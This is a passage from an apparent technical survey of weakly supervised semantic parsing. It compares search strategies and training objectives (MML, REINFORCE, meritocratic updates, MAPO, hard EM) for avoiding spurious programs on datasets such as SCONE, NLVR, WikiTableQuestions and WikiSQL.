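Doubling the size of the ordinary beam helped much less than adding the critic and merging states. On Alchemy and Tangram, most of the gain came from the critic. The domain with people needed both changes, and the standard deviation of its results between runs was still about 21 percentage points.

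The expert did worse than ordinary beam search, although it had more information. Muhlgay and colleagues suspected that it found many spurious programs. A parser given the target can select which people to move without using the instructions, and training the real parser on the resulting programs then teaches it little about language. The critic also uses the target, but it estimates how likely the real parser is to reach that target using only the instructions. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Muhlgay and colleagues did not count the spurious programs.

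### More programs and more noise

Searches on WikiTableQuestions provide more direct evidence that finding extra programs with the right answer doesn't always help. The 2015 floating parser allowed any operation at any point. Pasupat and Liang compared it with a version that allowed each operation only when the question contained certain words, such as "how", "many" or "total" for counting. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared their macros with the full grammar.

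| Search | Questions with an answer-correct candidate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Operations need trigger words | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Operations float freely | 76.7% | 37.0% |
| Macros only | 75.6% | 40.4% |
| Full grammar | 81.0% | 40.6% |

The first two rows come from one parser and the last two from another with broader rules, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. For the second parser, the middle column covers training questions and the last column covers development questions. In both pairs, the wider search found a right answer for more questions but left accuracy almost unchanged.

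Pasupat and Liang said the gap in the first pair arose because the version with trigger words generated fewer programs with the wrong meaning. Zhang and colleagues checked this kind of explanation by hand on 300 training questions. With either grammar, the highest-ranked program that gave the right answer also had the right meaning for 48.7% of the questions. The full grammar's additional hits therefore seem to have been mostly spurious. In one of their examples, a spurious program answers "Who got the same number of silvers as France?" by returning the nation listed after France, which happens to have the same number of silver medals.

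A parser cannot learn from a correct program that the search never finds, so a narrower search is not always better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied how many of the shortest answer-correct programs they kept for each question. Accuracy on the development questions was 39.7% with one program, 41.9% with five, 41.6% with ten, 43.1% with 50 and 42.7% with 100. Keeping only one program gave the lowest accuracy, probably because the shortest program is often spurious. Increasing the number from 50 to 100 did not help.

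Even when a search finds every program that gives the right answer, the learner must still choose which one to train on. For their arithmetic expressions, Li and colleagues used dynamic programming to list every expression with the right value. They narrowed the list by comparing the sentence with seven worked examples, then trained on the remaining expression to which the network gave the highest probability. Only about 45% of the expressions chosen for training were correct. The trained network got 72.7% of the test answers right, while the same network trained on annotated expressions got all of them right.

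The figure of 45% may overstate the problem. One error Li and colleagues describe is reading "five plus three times four" as 5 + (4 × 3), which changes the order of the words but equals the intended expression for any numbers. Still, the loss in accuracy shows that having the correct program on the list is not enough.

### From short programs to longer ones

*Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that starts with short programs, trains a parser on them and uses that parser to look for longer ones. The aim is to search widely while picking up fewer spurious programs.

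Besides WikiTableQuestions, they worked with the Cornell Natural Language Visual Reasoning dataset (NLVR). Its sentences describe simple pictures of boxes containing coloured shapes, and each sentence is labelled true or false for a given picture. The parser gets a structured description of each picture, so it doesn't have to recognise the shapes.

With only two possible answers, about half of all valid programs give the right answer for any one picture. Most sentences come with four pictures, and Dasigi and colleagues accepted a program only if it gave the right answer for all of them. If a program's results were like coin flips, it would pass this test with probability 1/16. Because the number of possible programs is huge, many spurious ones would still pass.

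The first round begins with an exhaustive search for programs that take at most ten steps to build. For each sentence or question, the method keeps the 10 or 20 best programs that give the right answer, then trains a parser on these fixed lists with MML. The lists provide a steady training signal from the start, whereas a search with an untrained parser would mostly fail or return spurious programs.

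The second stage continues training from this parser, using a beam to search for new programs at every update. When the parser stops improving, it searches the training data again with the maximum program length raised by two steps, and the programs it finds become the fixed lists for the next round. The rounds continue as long as accuracy on the development data rises. Exhaustive search beyond ten steps took too much computation, but a trained parser can find longer programs because it explores only the more promising candidates.

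In the first round on NLVR, the parser could handle "There is a tower with four blocks", which only requires checking for a box with four objects. By the last round shown in the paper's examples, it could handle a sentence about a tower of three blocks with a yellow block over a black one. The program for that sentence has to select the right boxes, take their objects, and then check colours and positions.

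To steer the search away from spurious programs, Dasigi and colleagues added a *coverage* signal. They wrote fewer than 40 rules for each dataset that link words to the operators one would expect in the program. On NLVR, for instance, "not" calls for a negation and "yellow" for the corresponding colour. The second stage then lowers the average value of a cost for the programs in the beam:

C = λS + (1 − λ)T

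Here S is the number of expected operators missing from the program. T is 0 if the program gives the right answer for every picture, and otherwise equals the largest value S could have for that sentence. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to coverage.

Suppose a sentence calls for three operators and λ is 0.4, the value that worked best on NLVR. An answer-correct program with all three operators has a cost of 0, and one with only one of them has a cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A program with all three but a wrong answer has a cost of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A wrong answer therefore still adds more to the cost here than missing operators do, but the cost now also distinguishes between answer-correct programs. It can't detect every error, since a spurious program can contain all the expected operators in the wrong arrangement.

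The next table shows how much coverage and the initial training on short programs helped on the public NLVR test set. *Four-image consistency* is the share of sentences that the parser judges correctly on all four of their images. It is stricter than accuracy, which scores each image separately.

| Starting point for the second stage | Coverage signal | Accuracy | Four-image consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
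| Untrained parser | no | 56.4% | 12.0% |
| Untrained parser | yes | 73.9% | 43.6% |
| Parser trained on short programs | no | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Parser trained on short programs | yes | 80.7% | 56.4% |

Without either kind of help, the parser learned almost nothing, and its accuracy was close to the 56.2% it would get by always giving the more common answer. Each kind of help made a large difference on its own, and using both worked best. Further rounds raised accuracy to 82.4% and four-image consistency to 61.3%.

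The gain was smaller on WikiTableQuestions, where the full method answered 43.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 42.2% for the same parser trained only on the first lists of short programs. Coverage also mattered less on this dataset. Dasigi and colleagues thought the method helped more on NLVR because the first search there returned a much higher proportion of spurious programs.

On NLVR, the share of training sentences with at least one answer-correct program rose from 51% in the first search to 75% in the last. On WikiTableQuestions, the share of training questions with such a program fell from 83.3% to about 71%, because the parser's beam search found programs for fewer questions than the exhaustive search had. Yet accuracy on the development questions rose from 40.0% to about 43%. Training on fewer questions evidently did not hurt, perhaps because many of the lost programs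 were spurious. The second stage of training may also explain part of the gain.

The programming language also affects the balance between easy search and clean training data. The language Dasigi and colleagues designed for NLVR has shortcuts that combine several operations into one, which keeps programs short and easy to find. Gupta, Singh and Gardner noticed in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) that these shortcuts give the same phrase different translations. "Items of at least two different colors" becomes one operator when the sentence is about the whole picture and another when it is about a box. A parser then has to learn the phrase twice, with less evidence for each translation.

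Gupta and colleagues replaced the shortcuts with a general operator that selects boxes by testing the objects inside them, so that the phrase has the same translation in both sentences. They kept the parser and training method of Dasigi and colleagues. Although the search could no longer rely on the shortcuts, four-image consistency on the public test set rose from 61.3% to 69.6%.

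## How training can strengthen a spurious program

Even when a search has found the correct program for a question, training may raise the probability of a spurious one instead. Guu and colleagues worked out why, using the three domains of SCONE, including the scenes with coloured hats and shirts. They compared maximum marginal likelihood (MML) with *expected-reward training*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program receives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. With either method, the search may keep missing the correct program, and even when the search finds it, the update may favour a spurious program that is already more likely.

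### Two objectives with almost the same gradient

For one training example, let P = Σ *R*(*z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) be the parser's chance of answering correctly, as defined earlier. It is also the parser's average reward. Expected-reward training maximises the sum of P over the training examples, and MML maximises the sum of its logarithm (apart from any penalty on large weights):

J_reward = Σ P

J_MML = Σ log P

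Suppose there are two questions. A parser that answers them correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has the same expected reward as one that answers each correctly with probability 0.5. The second parser scores higher under MML, because maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, and 0.5 × 0.5 is larger than 0.9 × 0.1.

As in the race-table example, neither objective depends on how P is divided among the answer-correct programs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about language models rewarded for right answers. How P ends up divided therefore depends on the steps that training takes.

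Those steps follow the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the parser's parameters raises the objective fastest. Since ∇log *p* equals ∇*p* divided by *p*, one can replace ∇*p* with *p* · ∇log *p*. This gives

∇P = Σ *R*(*z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) · ∇log *p*(*z* | *x*).

The gradient of log P is the same expression divided by P. Both objectives therefore have a gradient of the form

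∇J = Σ Σ *q*(*z*) · *R*(*z*) · ∇log *p*(*z* | *x*),

where the outer sum runs over examples and the inner one over programs. A step along ∇log *p*(*z* | *x*) makes program *z* more likely. Guu and colleagues call *q*(*z*) the *gradient weight*, because it determines how much of the update goes to raising the probability of *z*. For an answer-correct program, the two weights are

*q*_reward(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*)

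*q*_MML(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) / P.

The MML weights for each example add up to 1, whereas the expected-reward weights add up to P, the parser's probability of answering correctly. A question with a P of 0.001 therefore hardly influences expected-reward training, but under MML it counts as much as any other.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difference with a series:

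log P = −[(1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − P)² is the probability that two independent attempts both fail, (1 − P)³ the probability that three do, and so on. Expected-reward training keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most for questions the parser rarely answers correctly.

Guu and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by changing only *q* and keeping the parser and the search the same. With MML weights, the parser reached the right final state for 48.3% of the five-instruction test examples in Alchemy, 34.3% in Tangram and 33.5% in the scenes with people. With expected-reward weights, the figures were 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.0%.

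Expected-reward training doesn't always fail. With the more common REINFORCE algorithm, which samples programs instead of taking them from a beam, the parser reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%. MML with ordinary beam search did about as well, at 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5%. However, REINFORCE made progress only when the parser chose randomly some of the time, and this randomness also made the weights more even.

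### The search keeps finding the same programs

In practice, training estimates the gradient from the programs it finds. MML usually finds them with a beam search, while REINFORCE samples them from the parser's current distribution. Both methods mostly find programs to which the parser already assigns a high probability. If the correct program has a low probability, the search will probably miss it, training will not raise its probability, and the next search will probably miss it too.

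*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same cycle for spurious programs. In one example, the question is which nation scored the most points in a table of players. The answer is England, because Karen Andrew of England has 44 points, more than anyone else. A program that looks up Karen Andrew's nation also returns England. If the search finds this program in the first pass through the data, training raises its score, and later searches are more likely to find it again. Models with latent variables often need carefully chosen starting parameters to avoid such cycles, but Misra and colleagues note that the known ways of choosing them don't work for deep neural networks.

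Spurious programs often start training with an advantage because there are many of them and some are short. The parser that Guu and colleagues trained writes programs one symbol at a time, so shorter programs tend to start with a higher probability. In the example of the man in the yellow hat who moves to the left of the woman in blue, the spurious program moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1. It has four symbols: *red*, *hasShirt*, *1* and *move*. The correct program has six because it must also describe the woman and the place next to her.

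Suppose an untrained parser has ten equally likely choices at each step. The short, spurious program takes four steps, so its probability is 1/10⁴. The long, correct one takes six, so its probability is 1/10⁶, which makes the spurious program 100 times as likely at the start. Making every choice equally likely therefore doesn't make every program equally likely. To make programs equally likely, the parser would need an estimate of how many complete programs it could still reach after each choice.

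Sampling makes it especially hard for an unlikely program to recover. With 32 samples, a program with probability 0.001 appears at least once only about 3% of the time. Lochab and colleagues give the general rule that, with *K* samples, outputs with a probability far below 1/*K* get almost no training signal. Beam search can still find unlikely programs, because a beam of 32 has room for 31 others even when one program has nearly all the probability, whereas sampling would mostly draw that one repeatedly. But the beam helps only if the early pieces of the correct program score well enough to stay in it.

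### The update favours the likelier program

Now suppose that the search finds every program and training uses the exact gradient. Let a question have one spurious program with probability 0.1 and one correct program with probability 0.001, and let all other programs give wrong answers. Then P is 0.101, and the MML weights are

0.1 / 0.101 ≈ 0.99 for the spurious program and

0.001 / 0.101 ≈ 0.01 for the correct one.

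The correct and spurious programs earn the same reward, but about 99% of the update goes to the spurious one. Expected-reward training uses smaller weights, 0.1 for the spurious program and 0.001 for the correct one, but their ratio is the same. Increasing the step size doesn't solve the problem because it also enlarges the step towards the spurious program, and it may make training unstable.

To see how the gap between the two programs changes in a simplified model, suppose this is the only example and each program *z* has its own score *s*(*z*), which training can change freely. As in a log-linear parser, *p*(*z*) is proportional to exp(*s*(*z*)).

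Raising the score of program *k* increases its own probability at the rate *p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*)) and lowers that of any other program *z* at the rate *p*(*z*)*p*(*k*). Adding up these effects over the answer-correct programs gives

∂P/∂*s*(*k*) = *p*(*k*) · (*R*(*k*) − P).

For an answer-correct program, this is *p*(*k*)(1 − P). Under expected-reward training, the score gap between the spurious and the correct program therefore grows at the rate

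(1 − P) · (*p*_spurious − *p*_correct).

Under MML the rate is

(1 − P) · (*p*_spurious − *p*_correct) / P.

Both rates are positive as long as the spurious program is more likely than the correct one and P is below 1. The next table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1, assuming that the remaining probability of 0.899 is spread thinly over many programs that give wrong answers.

| | Spurious program | Correct program | Ratio |
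|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.100 | 0.00100 | 100 |
| After one expected-reward update | 0.108 | 0.00099 | 109 |
| After one MML update | 0.213 | 0.00088 | 241 |

The correct program becomes less likely even though it earned a reward. The update raises its score slightly but raises the spurious program's score much more, and the probabilities must add up to 1.

The gap grows faster under MML because the rate is divided by P, which is small. For a single example, the two gradients point in the same direction, so with small enough steps both methods take the parser along the same path at different speeds. The faster growth therefore doesn't make MML worse at choosing between the two programs. MML's advantage comes from how it balances different questions, since those with a small P still get substantial weight.

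The factor 1 − P also shrinks updates as the parser assigns more probability to the right answer. If the spurious program reaches a probability of 0.99, its question barely changes the parser any further, and any correction has to come from other questions.

In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) proved that when a one-layer model is trained with MML on one example with several acceptable outputs, the acceptable output that starts out most likely eventually ends up with all the probability. If several tie for most likely at the start, they end up sharing the probability equally. Small networks with hidden layers behaved similarly in their experiments.

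When training uses sampling, rewarded outputs that start with equal probabilities may not stay equal. In a small test by Lochab and colleagues with several such outputs, training strengthened whichever one happened to appear more often in the samples, until it had nearly all the probability.

Unlike the simplified model, real parsers don't score programs independently. Two programs that both contain *hasHat* share some parameters, so an update that raises one program's score can also raise the other's. Programs for different questions share parameters too.

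### A trained parser with the wrong program

Guu and colleagues give one training example on which MML with beam search led the parser to favor a spurious program. The instruction is to move a man in a purple shirt and red hat just to the right of a man in a red shirt and yellow hat. After training, the parser gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person in the row to position 2. This program produces the right final scene but ignores the shirts, the hats and the position of the man in the yellow hat.

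The next five programs on the parser's list also moved the second person, but to the wrong positions. Together, the six programs had about 98% of the probability, and none was correct.

Guu and colleagues also trained a parser with a partly random search and a "meritocratic" update, which gives more equal weights to all programs that produce the right answer. This parser gave no program a probability above 0.122 on this example and ranked several correct programs near the top. Yet the MML parser was more likely to produce the right final scene, so it did better on this example by MML's own objective.

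On the test examples, the MML parser's programs identified people only by their position in the row, never by the colour of their shirts or hats. The parser trained with the modified method learned to use both position and colour. The probability of 0.887 comes from a single example chosen for illustration, but the test examples show that the problem was more general.

### How other examples can correct the mistake

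Across a full dataset, correct programs have an advantage over spurious ones because a phrase usually means the same thing in many examples. If several instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct program for each contains *hasHat(yellow)*. The spurious programs might use a red shirt in one scene, position 3 in another and a blue hat in a third. The updates towards *hasHat(yellow)* therefore add up, while those towards the spurious alternatives tend to cancel out.

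A log-linear parser, for example, scores a program by adding up the weights of its features. One feature might be "the words 'yellow hat' occur with *hasHat(yellow)*". Liang shows that the MML gradient multiplies each program's features by *q*_MML(*z*) − *p*(*z* | *x*) and adds up the results. Every example that mentions a yellow hat can therefore change the same feature weight.

But this correction may start slowly. Suppose the gradient weights are 0.99 for a spurious program and 0.01 for the correct one in every example. The correct reading then needs about 99 examples to accumulate as much gradient weight as a spurious reading gets from one. If the spurious readings are all different, the correct one can still accumulate more weight than any of them in a large dataset. As it does, correct programs become more likely in every example that mentions a yellow hat, so their gradient weights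 grow and the correction speeds up.

The correction fails if the search doesn't find the correct programs, because only programs found by the search can add to the total. It is also weak for rare words, such as "sparse" in the geography questions, because few other examples can correct a wrong reading.

A third problem arises when the same spurious reading works in many examples. The table of players that Misra and colleagues use lists the highest scorers first, so a program that returns the nation in the first row also gives the answer "England". If the third row, which lists a player from France, were moved to the top, the program would wrongly return "France". But if most training tables list the highest value first, taking the first row will usually give the right answer to questions about the most points, goals or medals. The updates towards this reading then add up as they would for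 a correct one.

In the extreme case, nothing in the data distinguishes the two readings. Zombori and colleagues give the example of "Alice moves to the left of Bob" when the only evidence is that Alice ends up at position 1. If she ends up there every time, the program "move Alice to position 1" fits the data as well as the correct one.

In *partial-label learning*, each training item comes with several possible labels, only one of which is right. Researchers in this area measure this problem by the *ambiguity degree*, which *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) defines as the highest probability with which any particular wrong label accompanies a right one. The degree is 0 when the right label always appears alone, and 1 when some wrong label accompanies a certain right label every time, so that no item with that right label can rule out the wrong one.

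Even when only one answer fits all the data, a bad start can keep training from finding it. Zombori and colleagues tested this with two examples that had the same input. The first accepted output A or B, and the second accepted A or C, so only A was right for both. They first trained the model towards B and C, then trained it on the two examples with the MML objective. With three possible outputs, the model still found A, though often slowly. With ten, it missed A in six of 30 trials, and with 100 it missed A in all ten trials. The additional outputs were wrong for both examples, but they made the model more likely to get stuck on B or C.

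## Training updates that resist spurious programs

To address the two problems they had described, Guu and colleagues added randomness to beam search so that it would stop finding the same programs, and made the gradient weights more equal so that a likely program would no longer receive nearly the whole update. Later work often concentrated the update on a single program per question instead, which worked much better in some settings.

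### The test data

*Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* (Long, Pasupat and Liang, 2016) introduced the SCONE dataset. It has about 14,000 examples, each with a starting world and five instructions. A computer generated the changes to the world at random, and crowd workers described each change in words.

In the Alchemy domain, the world is a row of seven beakers, and the actions are pouring, draining and mixing coloured chemicals. In Tangram, the actions add, remove or swap shapes in a row. In Scene, people with coloured shirts and sometimes hats enter, leave, move along a stage or trade hats. Many instructions, such as "throw the rest out", "repeat step 3" and "he moves back", depend on earlier ones.

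Long and colleagues hid the stage's position numbers so that workers would describe a place by the people next to it rather than write "to position 2". The MML parser in the last section identified people only by position, so it learned something other than what the workers mostly wrote.

For training, Guu and colleagues split each example into pieces of one or two instructions, using the recorded world state after each instruction as the target. They still found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the correct answer, and almost all were spurious.

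### Randomized beam search

Randomized beam search fills the beam one place at a time. For each place, it takes the best-scoring remaining partial program with probability 1 − ε and a random remaining one with probability ε. With 32 places and ε = 0.15, about five places per step are filled at random. This gives a correct program whose first symbols score badly some chance of staying in the beam, whereas ordinary beam search keeps only the best-scoring partial programs.

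The table shows the share of test examples where the parser reached the correct world state after all five instructions. All rows use MML weights, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Search | Beam size | Alchemy | Tangram | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary | 128 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Randomized, ε = 0.05 | 32 | 45.5% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
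| Randomized, ε = 0.15 | 32 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| Randomized, ε = 0.25 | 32 | 48.6% | 27.3% | 35.7% |

With ε = 0.15, a beam of 32 did better in every domain than an ordinary beam of 128, and enlarging the ordinary beam further brought no gain. The 32.5% reported above for MML with ordinary beam search on Scene comes from the run that did best on validation data. The median across runs was 13.9%, so success with that method depended heavily on a lucky start.

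### The meritocratic update

The second remedy raises each MML weight to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

*q*_β(*z*) = *q*_MML(*z*)^β / Σ *q*_MML(*z*′)^β, summed over the answer-correct programs *z*′.

Guu and colleagues call this update *meritocratic* because programs with the same reward get more similar weights. With β = 1 the update is ordinary MML, and with β = 0 every program that produces the correct answer gets the same weight.

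In the earlier example, the spurious program had probability 0.1 and the correct one 0.001, which gave MML weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. With β = 0.25, the weights become 0.76 and 0.24. With β = 0, they are 0.5 each.

In the simplified model with one example and a separate score for each program, an update changes the score of an answer-correct program at the rate *q*(*z*) − *p*(*z*). The score gap between the spurious and the correct program therefore changes at the rate

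(*q*_spurious − *q*_correct) − (*p*_spurious − *p*_correct).

Under MML the rate is about 0.88, so the gap grows. With β = 0.25 it is about 0.42, so the gap grows about half as fast. With equal weights the first bracket is zero and the rate is −0.099, so the gap shrinks. One update with a step size of 1 has the following effect.

| | Spurious program | Correct program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.100 | 0.00100 | 100 |
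| β = 1 (MML) | 0.213 | 0.00088 | 241 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.00116 | 152 |
| β = 0 (equal weights) | 0.142 | 0.00157 | 91 |

But equal weights don't favour the correct program either. If the updates in this example continue, both programs end up with a probability of one half. If the search finds nine spurious programs and one correct one, 90% of the update goes to spurious programs, even if the parser gives them very low probabilities. *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing* (Liang, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the program "2 + 2" for the question "what is two times two". A parser that has learned from other questions what "times" means will give this program a low probability. MML will then give it little weight, but equal weighting makes no use of what the parser has learned.

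The separate test of β had mixed results. These are again medians for five instructions, all with randomized beam search and ε = 0.15.

| Gradient weights | Alchemy | Tangram | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (MML) | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| β = 0 (equal weights) | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Equal weights improved results a good deal on Scene and worsened them about as much on Tangram. Results on Scene also didn't change steadily with β, since β = 0.25 did worse than both extremes. One possible reason for the difference between domains is that Scene programs can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, so a short program that uses position can crowd out several better ones. Tangram programs can refer to a shape only by its place in the row or its role in an earlier action.

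On Alchemy, the final accuracy was similar, but the parser with equal weights reached 60% accuracy on validation data in half as many steps. Guu and colleagues concluded that a low β is most useful early in training, when the parser's probabilities mean little. They suggested raising β towards 1 as training proceeds, but did not test this.

Their full system reached 46.2% on Scene, compared with 32.5% for MML with ordinary beam search and 33.9% for the REINFORCE algorithm. This gain of more than 12 points combines the effects of randomized search, equal weights and a different network input, which describes the values computed so far instead of the last four symbols written. That input alone, with MML weights, raised the median on Scene from 33.5% to 43.1%, slightly more than equal weights did. On Alchemy and Tangram, the full system used plain MML weights and scored 52.9% and 37.1%. REINFORCE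 did just as well on Tangram, with 37.3%.

### Keeping good programs once the search has found them

Other researchers kept the expected-reward objective and tried to fix its worst weakness, which is that an untrained parser almost never finds a program that earns a reward.

*Neural Symbolic Machines* describes a parser for Freebase questions that is trained in two stages. In the first stage, a beam search looks for programs for each question, keeping up to 100 candidates at each step. The system stores the program with the highest reward found so far, choosing the shortest if several tie, and trains the parser on it as if an expert had written it. The paper calls the stored program *pseudo-gold*, since researchers often call annotated programs "gold". The search and the training alternate until the results settle, usually after five to eight rounds.

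In the second stage, the parser starts again from random parameters, because a parser that continued from the first stage got stuck. It trains on expected reward with a beam of only five programs. Training scales the probabilities in the beam to add up to 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the pseudo-gold program, so a program that earns a reward always gets a substantial gradient weight, even if the parser assigns it a very low probability.

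On validation questions, the first stage alone had an average F1 score of 60.1, expected-reward training alone 47.8, and the combination 67.2. On the test questions, Yih and colleagues' parser scored 66.8 when trained on answers and 71.7 when trained on programs. The combination scored 69.0, closing almost half of that gap.

The stored program can be spurious, and preferring the shortest one makes this more likely. For example, if someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth gives the right answer to a question about the place of death, and the tie-breaking rule does not favor the right relation. The second stage reduces this problem by giving the stored program only a small guaranteed share, so other programs in the beam can overtake it.

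Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), the method of Liang and colleagues, stores many programs for each question instead of one. (Its first author, Chen Liang, also led the work on *Neural Symbolic Machines* and is not the Liang of the earlier sections.) Let *B* be the memory buffer, which holds the answer-correct programs found so far for a question, and let π_B be their total probability under the current parser. The expected reward then splits into two parts:

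Σ *p*(*z*) · *R*(*z*) = π_B · (average reward inside *B*) + (1 − π_B) · (average reward outside *B*).

The parser computes the first part by going through the buffer or sampling from it. It estimates the second by sampling programs as usual and discarding any already in the buffer. This leaves the objective unchanged but makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It also prevents the parser from forgetting a program merely because it has stopped sampling it.

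At the start of training, however, π_B is close to zero, so the buffer would hardly count. MAPO therefore replaces π_B with a fixed minimum α whenever it is smaller, a step called *memory weight clipping*. The gradient weight of a stored program is then

*q*(*z*) = max(π_B, α) · *p*(*z*) / π_B.

While clipping is active, MAPO gives each stored program α times its MML weight. Once π_B exceeds α, the weight is *p*(*z*), as in ordinary expected-reward training. This switch happens separately for each question. Both before and after it, MAPO weights stored programs in proportion to their probabilities, so a spurious program that is 100 times as likely as the correct one gets 100 times the weight.

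MAPO also needs a thorough search to fill the buffer, so it records which partial programs it has fully explored and never revisits them. Before training, it generated 50,000 programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions and 1,000 for each in WikiSQL, a larger collection of simpler questions about tables. WikiSQL provides annotated SQL queries, but MAPO did not use them.

Liang and colleagues compared several updates with the same network. The figures are average accuracies on development questions over five runs.

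| Update | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | below 10% | below 10% |
| Equal weights | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| MML | 39.7% | 70.7% |
| Likeliest stored program only | 39.3% | 70.2% |
| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |
| MAPO without clipping | below 10% | below 10% |
| MAPO without the thorough search | below 10% | below 10% |

Equal weights came last among the methods that learned anything, by a clear margin on WikiTableQuestions, where spurious programs are plentiful. MAPO outperformed MML, although Guu and colleagues found that parsers trained with expected-reward weights learn almost nothing. Clipping explains most of this difference, because it raises those weights early in training, when they would otherwise be too small to have an effect. Later, giving less weight to questions with a low π_B may even help, since the buffer probably holds only spurious programs for many of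 them.

The published headline result of 46.3% on the WikiTableQuestions test set comes from combining ten parsers. A single one averaged 43.1%, about the same as the 43.7% of the parser that reused the shapes of earlier programs, so the gain over other kinds of parser was smaller than the headline result suggests.

### One formula for many updates

By 2018 researchers were training semantic parsers with MML, several kinds of reinforcement learning, and *margin* methods, which push the score of one chosen program above the scores of wrong ones. Misra and colleagues showed that all of these follow one equation. If *s*(*z*) is the parser's score for program *z*, the update is

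Δ = Σ *w*(*z*) · [∇*s*(*z*) − Σ *c*(*z*′) · ∇*s*(*z*′)],

where the outer sum runs over the programs that the search found and the inner one over all programs. The *intensity* *w* determines how strongly the update raises each program. The *competing distribution* *c* determines which programs it pushes down in exchange.

For MML, *w* is the MML weight and *c* is the parser's current distribution *p*, so the bracket equals ∇log *p*(*z*). The meritocratic update changes only *w*. A margin method puts all of *w* on the reference, which is the highest-scoring program that gives the correct answer. It puts *c* on a "violating" program, which has a lower reward than the reference but a score that isn't far enough below the reference's.

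Writing the methods this way makes their parts easy to combine. The usual margin method lowers the score of only the worst violator, so its updates can swing from one program to another. Misra and colleagues instead spread *c* equally over all violators. Accuracy on development data then changed by an average of 0.57 percentage points between passes, compared with 0.9 for the usual method.

They tested the updates on SQA, a set of 17,553 questions about tables, where each question may refer to the previous one. The results on the test questions fall into two groups.

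| Update | Right answers |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.4% |
| MML | 31.0% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | 31.3% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.5 | 31.7% |
| Meritocratic, β = ∞ | 41.6% |
| Margin, worst violator | 43.2% |
| Margin, all violators | 43.7% |

Making the weights more equal hardly mattered, but putting all the weight on the most likely program that gives the correct answer, by letting β go to infinity, added about ten points. The margin methods also choose one program and did slightly better. REINFORCE updates on one program at a time too, but it has to sample a rewarded program first, and it seldom did. A version that sampled from a better-informed search reached 42.6%.

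Misra and colleagues explain this by the quality of the search. The update can commit to one program when the search returns mostly good ones, but should spread weight over several when most are bad. Their search ranked partial programs at every step by how closely their results matched the given answer. When they also used the question's wording to guide the search, the β = ∞ update rose to 45.2% and the better margin method to 49.7%, while equal weights fell to 30.1%.

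### Training on the likeliest program only

Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, made the case for the single-program update. *Hard EM* is a variant of expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting models with latent variables. It replaces the sum in the MML objective with a maximum:

J_hard = Σ log max *p*(*z* | *x*), where the maximum is over the answer-correct programs *z* for each question.

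At each update, the parser scores all listed programs for a question, picks the most likely one, and trains on it as if it were the annotated program. This is the meritocratic update with β = ∞.

Min and colleagues also object that MML training doesn't match how the parser is used. MML raises the total probability of all answer-correct programs, regardless of how it is divided among them, but the trained parser typically runs only its most likely program. If ten answer-correct programs have a probability of 0.06 each and a wrong one has 0.1, the answer-correct programs total 0.6, yet the parser gives the wrong answer.

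Their method lists the candidate programs before training. For WikiSQL, they enumerated all simple queries with up to three conditions, a class that covers 99% of the development questions, and kept those that returned the right answer. This left a median of five queries per question, though the average was 346. They did the same for questions from DROP, a reading test in which the answer is a number that can be computed from numbers in a passage. One question asks how many yards longer one kicker's longest field goal was than another's only one. The right calculation is 40 − 36 = 4, but 41 − 37 and 10 − 6, which also use numbers from the passage, give the same answer.

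On the WikiSQL test questions, hard EM reached 83.9% accuracy, against 70.5% for MML with the same network and list of queries. The same network trained on annotated queries reached 86.2%. On the DROP questions, hard EM scored 52.8% and MML 39.7% with one network, but the scores were closer with another, at 45.0% and 43.8%. Hard EM's advantage on WikiSQL was largest for questions with more than three listed queries, as one would expect if spurious queries cause the harm. Its right answers also came mostly from correct programs. Of the 7,110 development questions it answered correctly, 88.5% had a query identical to the annotated one, and some of the other queries were correct too.

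Hard EM can reinforce a spurious program that the parser picks early in training. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, it gives the spurious program the entire update, only slightly more than the 99% that MML gives it. The difference is greater when the probabilities are close. With 0.06 and 0.04, for example, MML divides the update 60 to 40, while hard EM still gives the second program nothing.

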